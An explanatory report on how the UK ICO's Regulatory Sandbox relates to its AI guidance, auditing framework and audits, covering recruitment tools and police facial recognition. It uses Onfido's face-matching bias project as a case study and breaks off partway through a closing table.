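# How the UK ICO's Regulatory Sandbox connects to its AI guidance and auditing

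## How the ICO's sandbox works and why its advice is not an audit

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. Since 2019 it has run a Regulatory Sandbox, a free service in which its staff advise organisations that want to use personal data in new ways. Over the same years the ICO wrote guidance on artificial intelligence and built an AI auditing framework, a programme that gave its auditors procedures for examining AI systems. The ICO says its staff learn from sandbox projects and put some of what they learn into guidance. It is harder to establish how much the sandbox actually contributed.

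### The regulator and its vocabulary

Strictly speaking, the ICO no longer exists, because the Information Commission took over its functions on 30 September 2026. The regulator began in 1984 as the Data Protection Registrar and became the ICO in 2001, according to the ICO's *A year in review*. In law, the ICO was a corporation sole, which means that all its powers belonged to one person, the Information Commissioner. Parliament replaced that arrangement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Schedule 14 of the Act, which deals with the new body, took effect on 20 August 2025, according to the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026).

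The Commission is a body corporate whose executive and non-executive members share responsibility for decisions. Its role, responsibilities and powers have not changed, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the ministry that sponsors it. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) announced a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, which should report in early 2027. It also stated that the Commission had seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive in late November. References to the Information Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission, according to the provisions described in the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025). The old name is still in ordinary use, as in Stan's *ICO secures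 data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026), written eight days after the change, and it also appears in the sandbox documents.

The main laws the ICO enforces are the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018. Both concern personal data, which is information about someone who can be identified from it, either directly or by combining it with other information. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) found that some early sandbox participants wrongly assumed that encrypting or hashing their data had made it anonymous. The law still applies if the organisation keeps the key, or if someone could re-identify people by matching the data with another dataset.

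A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. The two roles have different legal duties, and several participants struggled to apply the distinction where a product depended on a long chain of suppliers. Special category data is sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, health, or biometrics used to identify a person, and an organisation needs an extra legal condition to use it. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis of the risks that a planned use of data poses to people. Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires one when that use is likely to create a high risk, which new technology often does.

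### From expression of interest to exit report

The ICO's sandbox gives participants time with people who know the law. It is not a sandbox in the software developer's sense of an isolated environment for running code. Under the rules in the ICO's *The Guide to the Sandbox*, it supplies no hosted systems, test data or money to buy data.

An organisation first sends the ICO an expression of interest. The ICO's *Who can apply to the Sandbox?* allows start-ups, large companies, voluntary organisations and public bodies to apply with anything from a proof of concept to an existing product they want to scale up. Staff check whether the idea fits the subjects the ICO currently wants to learn about, which are the emerging technologies in its *Our current areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox*. If it fits, they hold an engagement call about the public benefit and the legal difficulties, and they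 send the full application form only if the call is successful. The ICO then assesses how innovative the product is and how much good it might do, counting both the number of people who would benefit and the size of the benefit to each. It also considers whether it has the staff to help.

A successful applicant signs the terms and meets a dedicated member of the sandbox team. Within four weeks of that meeting, they together write a sandbox plan, which lists the agreed objectives and tasks (ICO, *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*). The plan may also set milestones, limits on testing, and safeguards for the people whose data the project uses. The participant must also prepare an exit plan for shutting the project down at any point with as little harm to those people as possible.

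Most of the advice then comes as steers, which are the ICO's informal, non-binding views on how the law applies to the project. According to the ICO's *What will be included in our bespoke Sandbox plan?*, staff may go through the planned processing step by step with the participant, run workshops with its designers, attend its development sprints, or comment on a draft DPIA or privacy notice. They can give a first steer on the initial idea and more as it becomes a prototype. They expect to hold at least three formal meetings, and they monitor high-risk projects more often.

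All this happens before launch or a large expansion. During the sandbox, a participant may process personal data for the new product only for a pilot, internal development, testing or demonstration. It must tell the ICO about any such pilot or test in advance. If using live data would probably create a high risk, the participant must also finish a DPIA first.

A project can last up to 12 months, though the ICO is equally willing to run one for eight weeks. It ends with a final meeting and an exit report summarising the work, according to the ICO's *What will happen when we exit the Sandbox?* The ICO normally publishes the report. Participants can comment on a draft, but the ICO alone decides what the report contains and when it appears. Participants also need the ICO's written consent to tell any outsider that they are in the sandbox, even after they leave. So almost everything the public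 knows about a project comes from the ICO or has its approval, which makes it harder to check whether the project changed the ICO's guidance.

### Ten participants, then a rolling intake

The ICO asked for views on a sandbox in autumn 2018 and opened a trial, or beta phase, to applications in March 2019, with a deadline of 24 May. It accepted ten of the 65 applicants, including Heathrow Airport, NHS Digital and the identity-checking company Onfido. Applicants had to show that their use of personal data was innovative, that the public would benefit, and that the project lay in a difficult or "grey" area of the law. Hulme's *Combining privacy and innovation* dates the start of the beta phase to September 2019.

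The ICO had planned for all ten participants to leave the sandbox within a year. The COVID-19 pandemic arrived six months in, and nine of them left between June 2020 and March 2021.

The ICO then made two changes. It added the expression-of-interest stage after some applicants complained about the effort of completing a long form for an application that might fail. It also replaced the fixed cohort, in which a set group enters together, with what it calls a "roll on roll off" model, in which another organisation can join when one leaves. The sandbox reopened on this basis in November 2020, and the ICO had accepted eight more organisations by the time it published the beta review a year later. Applications have not always been open under this model, however. For the 2024 intake, the ICO took expressions of interest only between October and December 2023.

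The ICO's *Objective 2* says the sandbox had helped "more than 25 organisations" by 2025/26, and also mentions funding to explore legislation for real-world testing. The figure of 25 looks like a loose minimum, because the beta review and the ICO's *Latest news* and *Current projects* together name about 35 projects that entered between 2019 and February 2026, some of them involving several organisations. Either figure makes the sandbox a small service. Several of the later entrants use AI, including West Yorkshire Police, with a machine-learning tool for assessing risk in domestic abuse cases.

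### Advice without approval

The ICO asks each participant to sign an entry letter and terms that run to 17 pages, and much of the text limits how far its advice can be treated as a guarantee. The terms use the word "Feedback" for everything the ICO provides, from steers to the exit report. Under clause 1.5, Feedback is based on the information the participant chose to share and on UK data protection law at the time. Under clause 1.6, it therefore "should not be viewed as a full examination or audit", and it will not identify every risk or possible area of non-compliance. This applies even if the ICO raises problems the participant had not mentioned, so a participant cannot later argue that the problems the ICO found were the only ones.

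In practice, the sandbox differs from an audit in scope as much as in rigour. Sandbox staff look at one product, and mostly at the questions in the plan. The ICO's *During the Sandbox* confirms that they do not search the rest of the organisation for breaches. When they review progress, they check that the participant is keeping to the plan.

The advice also does not bind the ICO. Under clause 1.11, the ICO may take a different position later, for example because it has new information or a court has ruled. Clause 1.12 adds that acceptance into the sandbox does not prevent action by the ICO or other regulators, that Feedback does not bind the courts, and that customers and other third parties keep all their rights. In the entry letter, the ICO undertakes only to "have regard to" views it expressed in the sandbox if it later considers enforcement.

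It does offer one real protection, which it calls comfort from enforcement. If a participant inadvertently breaks data protection law while developing or testing its product in the sandbox, the ICO will not move immediately to enforcement. It will talk to the participant first and establish the facts. It expects that enforcement would then be unlikely to be appropriate where the participant:

1. tried to identify risks and put suitable mitigation in place;
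2. reports any actual or potential breach of data protection law to the ICO immediately;
3. has acted on the steers it received in the sandbox;
4. stops the processing in question; and
5. deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily.

A participant must meet all five conditions, because the list joins them with "and", and even then it has an expectation rather than a promise. The third condition is in tension with clause 1.10, under which nobody has to follow Feedback. A participant may ignore a steer, but it then fails the third condition, and the ICO warns in the same clause that it may also be breaking the law. A steer is therefore legally non-binding, but a company's lawyer would probably still advise following it.

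Participants' ordinary legal duties continue throughout the project. A participant that suffers a reportable personal data breach must tell the ICO within 72 hours. If the ICO looks at the product again after the project ends, it will count earlier cooperation in the participant's favour. It is more likely to take enforcement action if it discovers that the participant withheld something important.

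A participant can also ask for a "statement of regulatory comfort" when it leaves the sandbox, which is separate from comfort from enforcement. Where possible, the ICO will state that, on the information it had, it came across no indication that the product would infringe the law. The ICO may revoke the statement if the law, the market or its information changes. Participants may not call their products "ICO-approved".

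The ICO has not always been this cautious itself. In the beta review, the ICO reports telling FutureFlow, a start-up that monitors flows of money for signs of crime, that its platform appeared likely to process data securely and without a breach. Two sentences later, the ICO writes that prospective partners can be confident that FutureFlow's operating model "is compliant". Clause 8.3 of the current terms would forbid a participant from suggesting that the ICO had accepted its model as compliant.

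### How the ICO may reuse what it learns

Clause 7, on confidentiality, contains the contractual link between the sandbox and the guidance. Participants must mark what they regard as confidential and explain why, and the ICO promises to protect that material, with exceptions. Clause 7.3 allows the ICO to use a participant's information, including confidential information, to help develop guidance, policies and resources for the public, but only "on an anonymised basis".

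So the clause clearly permits the ICO to use lessons from the sandbox in its guidance, and the ICO advertises the chance to inform future guidance as a benefit of taking part. But the clause doesn't require it to use those lessons. Nothing in the terms requires the ICO to record which project prompted which change, and the anonymity that protects participants makes changes harder to trace. Readers have to rely on the ICO to say what a named project contributed, in an exit report or elsewhere.

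The ICO can also use information from the sandbox in enforcement. Clause 7.2 lets it disclose confidential information to fulfil any of its functions, and the entry letter mentions possible action over issues that come to light through the sandbox. The ICO is more reassuring in its public account, where it cites its confidentiality duties under section 132 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It says the sandbox team shares information with colleagues only where sandbox work needs it or where sharing would not breach those duties, though the second condition leaves the ICO considerable discretion.

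### The sandbox and the AI guidance by date

The ICO published two main documents on AI during the beta phase. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, on how to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect, came out before any participant had left the sandbox. The *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* followed within weeks of the first participant leaving. Staff could have passed on lessons while projects were still running, but completed projects could more easily have influenced later revisions than the first editions.

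| Date | Sandbox | AI guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019 | Beta phase opens to applications | |
| September 2019 | Beta phase begins with ten participants | |
| May 2020 | | ICO publishes *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* |
| June 2020 | First beta participant leaves | |
| July 2020 | | ICO publishes *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* |
| November 2020 | Sandbox reopens with rolling entry | |
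| March 2021 | Ninth beta participant leaves | |
| November 2021 | ICO publishes its beta review | |

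## The AI auditing framework, the guidance it produced and the audits that use it

The ICO first published its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* as a draft in February 2020, then called guidance on the AI auditing framework. The ICO had wanted a clear method for auditing AI systems, and it decided to share the thinking behind that method with the organisations it might audit. It had already covered some of the same topics in a report on big data, AI and machine learning, published in 2014 and updated in 2017. By 2020 it believed that the report did not cover all the risks AI had created or all the ways organisations had found to handle them.

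### Three outputs

According to the ICO's *About this guidance*, the framework has three outputs:

- tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigation and assurance teams;
- the *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which combines the ICO's interpretation of the law with its advice on good practice; and
- a toolkit for organisations that want to audit their own AI systems.

ICO auditors may check material off site, run tests and interview staff on site, and in some cases recover and analyse evidence, including the AI system itself. Sandbox staff do nothing comparable, and the sandbox terms state that the staff's advice is separate from an audit.

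The ICO's auditors use the guidance as a basis for their work, so an organisation that reads it learns roughly what they will look for. The guidance is also written for data protection officers, lawyers, senior managers and the engineers who build the systems. For each main area of risk, the ICO describes the problem, explains how AI may make it more likely or more harmful, and suggests ways to control it. The ICO calls this a risk-based approach, but an organisation must obey the law even where the risks are low. An organisation that cannot reduce the risks enough may have to stop the project.

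The guidance covers only data protection law, so an organisation could follow all of it and still break the Equality Act 2010, the main British law against discrimination.

### One control, from risk to evidence

The audit toolkit consists of controls, arrangements that an organisation should have in place. Each entry states the control and the risk of not having it, then lists "ways to meet our expectations" and some further options. One control in the ICO's *Contracts and third parties* deals with who is a controller and who is a processor, a question that troubled several sandbox participants.

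The control is that the organisation has considered which parties in the AI system's supply chain are controllers and which are processors, and documented its decision. The risk is that if nobody decides, all the parties will probably fail to meet their legal duties. To meet the ICO's expectations, the organisation first separates the processing into distinct operations, each with its own purpose. For example, if an employer buys a tool that ranks CVs, ranking applicants for the employer is one operation, and using the same CVs to improve the supplier's model is another. The supplier might be a processor for the first and a controller for the second.

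The organisation then needs evidence that it thought about this. The ICO suggests emails, meeting minutes, or the documents that specify the model's design. It also expects the organisation to have a question about roles in its DPIA template, a formal agreement in the contract, and an explanation in the privacy information it gives people.

Two further controls are a written contract that sets out each party's responsibilities, including who actually decides the purposes and means of the processing, and a regular check that the parties still act as the contract describes. The check matters because a supplier can gradually start making decisions that belong to its customer. An auditor can therefore compare the original reasoning, the signed contract and the daily running of the system, and see where they differ.

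Some of the toolkit's expectations are not legal duties. For example, under its control on audit programmes, the ICO suggests employing an external auditor, which the UK GDPR does not generally require. Parts of the toolkit also predate recent changes in the law. The ICO wrote its control on solely automated decisions around Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

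### What the 2020 consultation changed

The ICO gave people until 1 April 2020 to comment on the draft guidance, then extended the deadline to 1 May because of the pandemic. According to its summary, it received 65 responses, of which 48 followed its survey and 17 were separate documents.

Respondents found the draft clear about what they should consider (33 to 15) and its risk statements and examples of controls useful (40 to 9). They were less happy with its layout, with 27 finding information easy to locate and 18 not. The survey also asked whether each section had the right level of detail.

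| Section of the draft | Just right | Too vague | Too detailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About this guidance | 32 | 11 | 5 |
| Accountability and governance | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | 21 | 20 | 7 |
| Security and data minimisation | 27 | 14 | 5 |
| Individual rights | 25 | 15 | 5 |

In every section, more people wanted greater precision than wanted less detail. On governance and lawfulness, the two sections most closely concerned with what the law requires, almost as many people wanted greater precision as were satisfied. These are small numbers from people who chose to reply, and the ICO could not identify the sector of 30 of the 65 respondents. Of the rest, 20 came from the private sector and two from the public sector.

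The written comments were more useful than the scores. Some respondents could not tell whether the document was advice on best practice or an interpretation of the law, and the fact that auditors would use it as a standard confused them further. In response, the ICO used "must" in the final guidance for legal obligations and "should" for good practice. An organisation faces no penalty for ignoring a "should" if it complies with the law in another way.

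Others asked whether the ICO had the power to audit algorithms. The ICO answered that the Data Protection Act 2018 lets it carry out various audits and investigations, and that it believes these powers extend, in some cases, to recovering and analysing AI systems. It cited no section or court ruling, so this is the regulator's own view of its powers.

The ICO also replaced the draft's term for conflicts between goals, "trade-offs", with "competing interests". For example, an organisation might want more data about a minority group so that its system makes fewer mistakes about members of that group, but the law requires it to collect no more data than it needs. The ICO decided that "trade-offs" was misleading because it suggested that an organisation could give up one legal obligation to meet another. An organisation must balance competing interests while meeting all its obligations. The ICO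 also broke up the separate discussion of specific conflicts and moved parts of it into the relevant sections.

The draft included a worked example of a mathematical method for assessing trade-offs. Several respondents doubted that real organisations could use such a method. The ICO agreed and removed the example, leaving a short discussion and a warning that these methods are hard to put into practice.

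On several other points the ICO gave only part of what respondents wanted:

- **Impact assessments.** Respondents objected that the law does not require a DPIA for every use of AI on personal data. The ICO accepted this, but it still thinks that the "vast majority" of such systems need one. An organisation that decides against a DPIA must document why.
- **Leaks from trained models.** The draft made developers responsible for ensuring that their clients' use of a model did not expose the personal data behind it. In the final version, developers must assess and reduce that risk, and the ICO no longer expects them to eliminate it.
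- **Fairness.** Some techniques for making an algorithm statistically fairer do not help an organisation comply with equality law, and may conflict with it. The ICO added warnings to that effect, while keeping the guidance to data protection.
- **Retraining.** Respondents disputed the claim that retraining a model to correct or erase someone's data should not be prohibitively expensive. The ICO conceded that it sometimes could be, though it expects the cost to be lower for organisations that manage their models well.

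Some respondents claimed that "faceprints", the numerical descriptions of faces inside a recognition model, are not personal data because only that model can use them. The ICO rejected this argument, saying that faceprints are identifiable within the model and are special category data when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely.

This is a fairly good record of outside influence on the guidance, because the ICO answers each group of criticisms and often identifies a specific edit. The record does not include the critics' names or any mention of the sandbox.

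### Explaining decisions to the people they affect

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* came instead from the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement between the government and the AI industry. The ICO wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

Their research included round tables with industry and two citizens' juries, in which members of the public heard from expert witnesses and discussed several imagined AI decisions. The jurors' views depended on the setting. For medical decisions they tended to value an accurate system over one that could explain itself, while explanations mattered more to them in recruitment and criminal justice. The guidance accordingly has no single model explanation. It describes six types, from which an organisation chooses according to the decision and the person affected:

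- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what data went into the decision and how the organisation used it.
- **Fairness:** the steps taken to avoid biased or unfair results.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate, reliable and secure the system is.
- **Impact:** the effects that the system and its decisions may have on the person and on society.

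A rejected job applicant might want the rationale for the decision and the name of someone who can review it, while a patient might care more about the system's accuracy.

The ICO recommends reading *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* together with the *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. The first deals mainly with explanations to the people affected, and the second adds what managers and compliance staff need to understand. After the 2020 consultation, the ICO clarified that people have a specific right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is solely automated and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. When a person makes the final decision with help from AI, that right does not apply, but the organisation still has general duties of fairness and transparency.

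### Recruitment tools and police facial recognition

The ICO has used its audit powers on AI in a few areas rather than across the economy. *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists three priorities in the ICO's June 2025 AI and biometrics strategy: the development of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police use of facial recognition.

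The recruitment work began before the strategy, and in November 2024 the ICO reported on voluntary audits of companies that develop or supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others inferred gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name, and the ICO considered such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. Some suppliers collected far more data than they needed, and some had wrongly classed themselves as processors, a mistake that the toolkit's control on roles should catch. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part.

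In 2025/26, the ICO turned from the suppliers to the employers. Its *Recruitment Rewired* report of March 2026 is based on research rather than audits. According to Arnold & Porter, it found that many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates without adequately telling them. Several employers did not know, or did not acknowledge, that they were doing this. According to the law firm Reed Smith, many organisations said that a person reviewed the results, but the review was often inconsistent or superficial. Having someone approve the results without really considering them does not exempt an organisation from the rules on solely automated decisions.

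The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about jobseekers, and all of them committed to acting on its recommendations. A later check would be needed to show whether candidates' treatment had improved.

Police facial recognition software compares faces with images of people the police are looking for. The ICO audited forces that had adopted it early, and published reports on South Wales and Gwent in August 2025 and on Essex and Leicestershire in March 2026. It called the findings encouraging because the forces had processes for identifying risks to lawfulness, fairness and accountability.

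That overall verdict concerns how the forces manage risk, and a force with sound procedures can still use software that misidentifies people. The ICO's summary of the audits gives no error rates. In research the ICO published in May 2025, 63% of people were comfortable with police use of the technology, but 54% worried that it could infringe their privacy. Accuracy was the most common priority for regulation, at 53%.

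The ICO can also open an investigation when it suspects a breach. In February 2026 it began formal investigations of X and xAI over Grok, xAI's AI system, and its potential to produce harmful sexualised images of people. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into the system. The maximum fine for breaching the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

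### From guidance to a statutory code

The ICO can revise the *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* at any time because the guidance is not a statutory code of practice, which is guidance that legislation requires the regulator to write. The largest revision came in March 2023, after businesses asked for clearer advice on fairness. The ICO expanded that part of the guidance and added an annex on fairness at each stage of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to using and monitoring the system.

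The plan for a code for organisations developing or using AI came from the government's growth policy. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, met the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, on 17 March 2025 to agree commitments that included the code, Local Government Lawyer reported the next day. In a letter to ministers in January 2026, the ICO said the aim was a single set of rules that would build on its existing guidance on AI and biometrics.

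Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 then made the code a legal duty, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and it must include guidance on children's data. The regulations do not define AI. In a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the minister responsible, Ian Murray, told a parliamentary committee that there was no single agreed definition and that leaving one out would let the ICO decide which issues to address.

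Murray also described the ICO's codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance" on existing obligations. Arnold & Porter expect this code to have the same weight as the ICO's existing codes on children's data and data sharing, which courts must take into account in relevant cases and the ICO must consider when it enforces the law. This would give the code much more weight than a sandbox steer. Departing from the code would not in itself be illegal, but an organisation would need a good explanation of how it had complied with the law some other way.

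While it prepares the code, the ICO is also rewriting its ordinary guidance on automated decisions, and it consulted on a draft between 31 March and 29 May 2026. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO as saying that the 2025 Act changed the rules from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The draft's test for "meaningful human involvement" requires someone to actively review the decision before it takes effect. Many of the employers in *Recruitment Rewired* would probably have failed to show that they did this.

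Arnold & Porter wrote in August that the ICO had indicated it would finish this guidance over the summer. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on AI in online advertising dated 13 November, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

On 8 October, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, systems that can carry out tasks such as booking or buying for someone. Developers, users and experts had until 20 November to explain how they handle six subjects, including security, accountability and automated decisions, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). The ICO will use their answers and its findings on advertising to write the code. An expert panel must consider the code before it goes to Parliament, though the panel may not examine matters of national security. Arnold & Porter do not expect the code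 to take effect until 2027.

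## What sandbox projects contributed to the AI guidance

The ICO credits only one of its ten beta participants, the online identity-checking company Onfido, with contributing to its AI guidance. In its November 2021 beta review, the ICO wrote that its work with Onfido "fed into" that guidance, but did not say which passages it affected. Readers can compare the ICO's advice to Onfido with the AI guidance, because the ICO published a report on the project and Onfido published its research.

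### How Onfido reduced the bias in its face matching

Someone opening a bank account online might have to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Onfido's software estimates whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces belong to the same person, and the bank then decides whether to accept the customer. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), Onfido recognised that its face matching probably did not work equally well for everyone. The company entered the sandbox in July 2019 to measure and reduce this bias while complying with data protection law.

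Under the sandbox plan, Onfido would label images by group, measure the errors for each group, and try different ways of retraining the software. It would then test the retrained software on a new set of labelled images and continue to monitor it.

Onfido's researchers published their results in February 2020 in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues). They trained the software on 6.8 million pairs of images, each with a selfie and a photo of an identity document. European documents appeared in 61% of the pairs, Asian documents in 4.7% and African documents in 0.5%.

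The software converts each face into a list of numbers and counts two faces as a match when their lists are close enough. It can wrongly match two different people (a false acceptance), which could let a fraudster use someone else's passport, or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false rejection), which could shut out a genuine customer. Making the test stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

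Bruveris and colleagues set the threshold so that the software wrongly accepted one in 100,000 mismatched pairs overall. At that setting, a model trained on public photographs rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs. Further training on Onfido's images cut this to 0.6% but widened the differences between groups. The false acceptance rate for African faces and documents was roughly one in 1,000, about 100 times the overall rate, compared with 1.5 times for Europe and America.

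The researchers then changed how often the software saw each group during training. In one version, they drew images from Africa and from Asia three times as often as images from any other continent. In another, they measured the errors at intervals and adjusted the weights so that a group with ten times as many false acceptances received four times the weight. With this kind of reweighting, they reduced Africa's false acceptance rate from 63 times Europe's to 2.5 times, without adding any African images.

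However, false rejections rose slightly when the researchers reweighted by country instead of by continent. Women's false acceptance rate had been about twice men's before this change, and although both rates fell, the gap widened. Continental averages also hid large differences. In a model reweighted by continent, the false acceptance rate within China was about six times the rate for Asia as a whole.

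The researchers warned that ethnicity might not be the only cause of the gaps, because cameras and the security features printed on documents also vary between countries. They could not release the images because of data protection obligations, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. The ICO apparently did not test the software itself, as it wrote that Onfido had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly.

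### Onfido's two roles

Onfido trained its software on images from its clients, which raised the question of whether it was a controller or a processor. The sandbox plan had not covered this. Businesses that buy AI services usually consider themselves the controller and the supplier a processor. The ICO agreed that this is often correct, but Onfido was also using the images to improve its own product.

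The ICO and Onfido discussed whether Onfido was a controller or a processor at a workshop in December 2019. The ICO concluded that Onfido was probably a processor when it checked someone's identity for a client, but a controller when it trained its models on the same images. Onfido decided how to combine images from different clients and how to conduct the research. The clients would benefit from better software, but that did not make Onfido their processor for this work.

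As a controller, Onfido needed its own lawful basis for the training. The ICO suggested legitimate interests, which requires an organisation to weigh its reasons for using the data against the interests of the people concerned. In its assessment, Onfido recognised that keeping the images longer created a security risk, and that people might later be checked by software trained on their own faces.

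Onfido also had to tell people how it was using their images, although most had no direct contact with the company. Clients often customised the screen that captured the photos so that Onfido's name did not appear. Onfido therefore required its clients by contract to inform people, and published its own privacy notice. The ICO called this a substantial effort and identified no further steps, but said it was still developing its thinking on privacy notices in complex AI supply chains.

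### Why the labels were more sensitive than the faces

Biometric data is special category data only if an organisation uses it to uniquely identify someone. Identity checks have that purpose, so Onfido's clients needed an extra legal condition for them. During training, Onfido used similar measurements of faces to improve the software, not to identify anyone. The ICO therefore considered the training biometrics unlikely to be special category data.

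Onfido labelled each person by the country that had issued their document, so someone with a French identity card was labelled "French/European". The ICO thought that these labels would probably reveal racial or ethnic origin, which is special category data whatever the purpose. The labels could therefore need more legal protection than the facial measurements they described.

The ICO thought the most appropriate condition for the labels was the one for equality of opportunity or treatment, in Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018. It allows an organisation to use some kinds of special category data to check whether it treats different groups equally. The organisation must not use the data to make decisions about particular individuals or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and it cannot use the data of someone who has objected. It also needs a short policy document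 explaining its compliance measures and how long it keeps the data.

### What the ICO kept from the draft guidance

About two months after the workshop, in its draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* (dated 14 February 2020), the ICO took the same position on suppliers as it had with Onfido. A company that processes data for a client and then uses the same data to improve its own models "is a controller for this processing". The company should say so from the outset and find its own lawful basis, and the client must agree to the reuse. The ICO's example was a recruitment consultant's system for scoring job applicants.

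The draft also matched the advice to Onfido on data used to reduce bias:

- Biometric data used to test for discrimination, and not to identify anyone, is not special category data.
- Racial labels are special category data.
- The equality condition can cover this kind of testing.

In one of the draft's examples, a university researcher adds racial labels to a set of faces to test facial recognition systems. This is close to Onfido's project, although the researcher relies on a different condition, the one for research. The ICO illustrated the equality condition with a company checking whether its CV-scoring system discriminated by religion.

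The match and the dates are consistent with the ICO's claim about Onfido, but they do not prove it. The ICO's lawyers could have reached the same view of suppliers without Onfido, from the legal definition of a controller. Sandbox staff may also have been applying ideas from a draft that their colleagues were already writing. The ICO dates the workshop on roles but not its advice on biometrics and labels, so that advice may have come after the draft.

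By July 2020, the ICO had apparently dropped the explicit rule on reusing clients' data. Some respondents to the consultation had argued that the draft treated certain processors' activities as controllers' activities. In its summary of the responses, the ICO said it had aligned the section more closely with its general guidance on controllers and processors. It also said some questions, such as how to assign the two roles when part of the processing happens in the cloud, raised policy issues, which it planned to discuss with the government and address when it revised its cloud computing guidance in 2021.

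The ICO's revised *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) is less definite than the draft about which decisions make a company a controller. The draft listed decisions that would probably do so, such as choosing the training data, what the model predicts and how to test it. The 2023 version presents the same list as questions about what "could" make a company a controller, for the ICO to answer in future guidance.

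This part of the 2023 version almost certainly dates from 2020. It still refers to a future review of the cloud guidance "in 2021", and the only change the ICO lists for that chapter is new material on DPIAs. Computer Weekly's article on the original launch, *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, also quotes wording on controllers that matches the 2023 text.

The 2023 version kept some of what the ICO told Onfido. In one example, a company develops its own AI model and lets clients send it images to classify. The ICO considers the company probably a controller when it trains the model and probably a processor when it classifies a client's images. The ICO divided Onfido's roles the same way, but it does not say in this example that the training images came from clients.

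Another example, which was not in the draft's section on roles, describes a supplier that keeps a separate model for each client. Each client decides whether to use its own data to improve its model, and the supplier remains a processor as long as the separation is complete and auditable. Onfido instead pooled images from many clients. A careful reader could infer from this example that pooling might make a supplier a controller, but the example does not state this.

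The ICO stated its main conclusion about Onfido more clearly in the draft and in the project report than in the final guidance, which Onfido supposedly influenced. An AI supplier that read only the final guidance could miss it. The section on roles in *SCL's AI and Data Protection*, a legal commentary from October 2020, begins with the ICO's acknowledgement that roles can be complex. As late as November 2024, the ICO's audits of recruitment tools found suppliers that had wrongly classed themselves as processors.

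There is less to compare on data used to reduce bias. The ICO mentioned no change to its position on bias testing when it summarised the 2020 consultation. In 2023, it listed "processing personal data for bias mitigation" among the contents of its new chapter on fairness. It attributed the update to requests from industry and a commitment in its strategic plan, and did not mention Onfido.

### Who received credit at the time

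The ICO launched the guidance in July 2020, describing it as the result of two years of research and consultation by Professor Reuben Binns and the ICO's AI team. It also thanked a "wide range of stakeholders" for their feedback, a group that could include Onfido. The consultation summary does not mention the sandbox. The section on related ICO work in the guidance's current introduction lists only the earlier report on big data and the guidance written with the Alan Turing Institute.

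The lack of acknowledgement is weak evidence that the sandbox did not contribute to the guidance, because regulators rarely list every conversation that informed a document, and the sandbox terms allow the ICO to use participants' information only in anonymous form. But Onfido's participation was already public, and the ICO could have acknowledged the project without revealing anything confidential.

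The ICO's account also changed. In the Onfido report of September 2020, two months after the guidance came out, the ICO only "hoped" that the project would help it develop its thinking on AI supply chains. Fourteen months later, it wrote in the beta review that the work had fed into the guidance. Both statements can be true if staff passed on some lessons early and expected to use others later. Most likely, Onfido gave the people writing the guidance a real case that helped them test rules they were already considering.

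### The evidence for other projects

The ICO's most specific claim about a sandbox project's effect on its guidance concerns Yoti, which estimates people's ages from their faces and wanted to extend its technology to children aged six to 12. According to the *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* (2024), this work helped the ICO amend its definition of when biometric data is special category data.

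Even so, it does not give the old and new wording. Yoti cannot have been the source of the idea that the purpose of using biometric data matters, because the ICO had already applied it in its 2020 draft and in its advice to Onfido. The change was to the ICO's general guidance on special category data, but it matters to any company that uses AI to analyse faces.

The table ranks the main claims from the ICO's 2021 and 2024 reviews, starting with the most specific.

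| Project | Contribution reported by the ICO | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoti: age estimation from faces | Helped amend the definition of special category biometric data | Named change |
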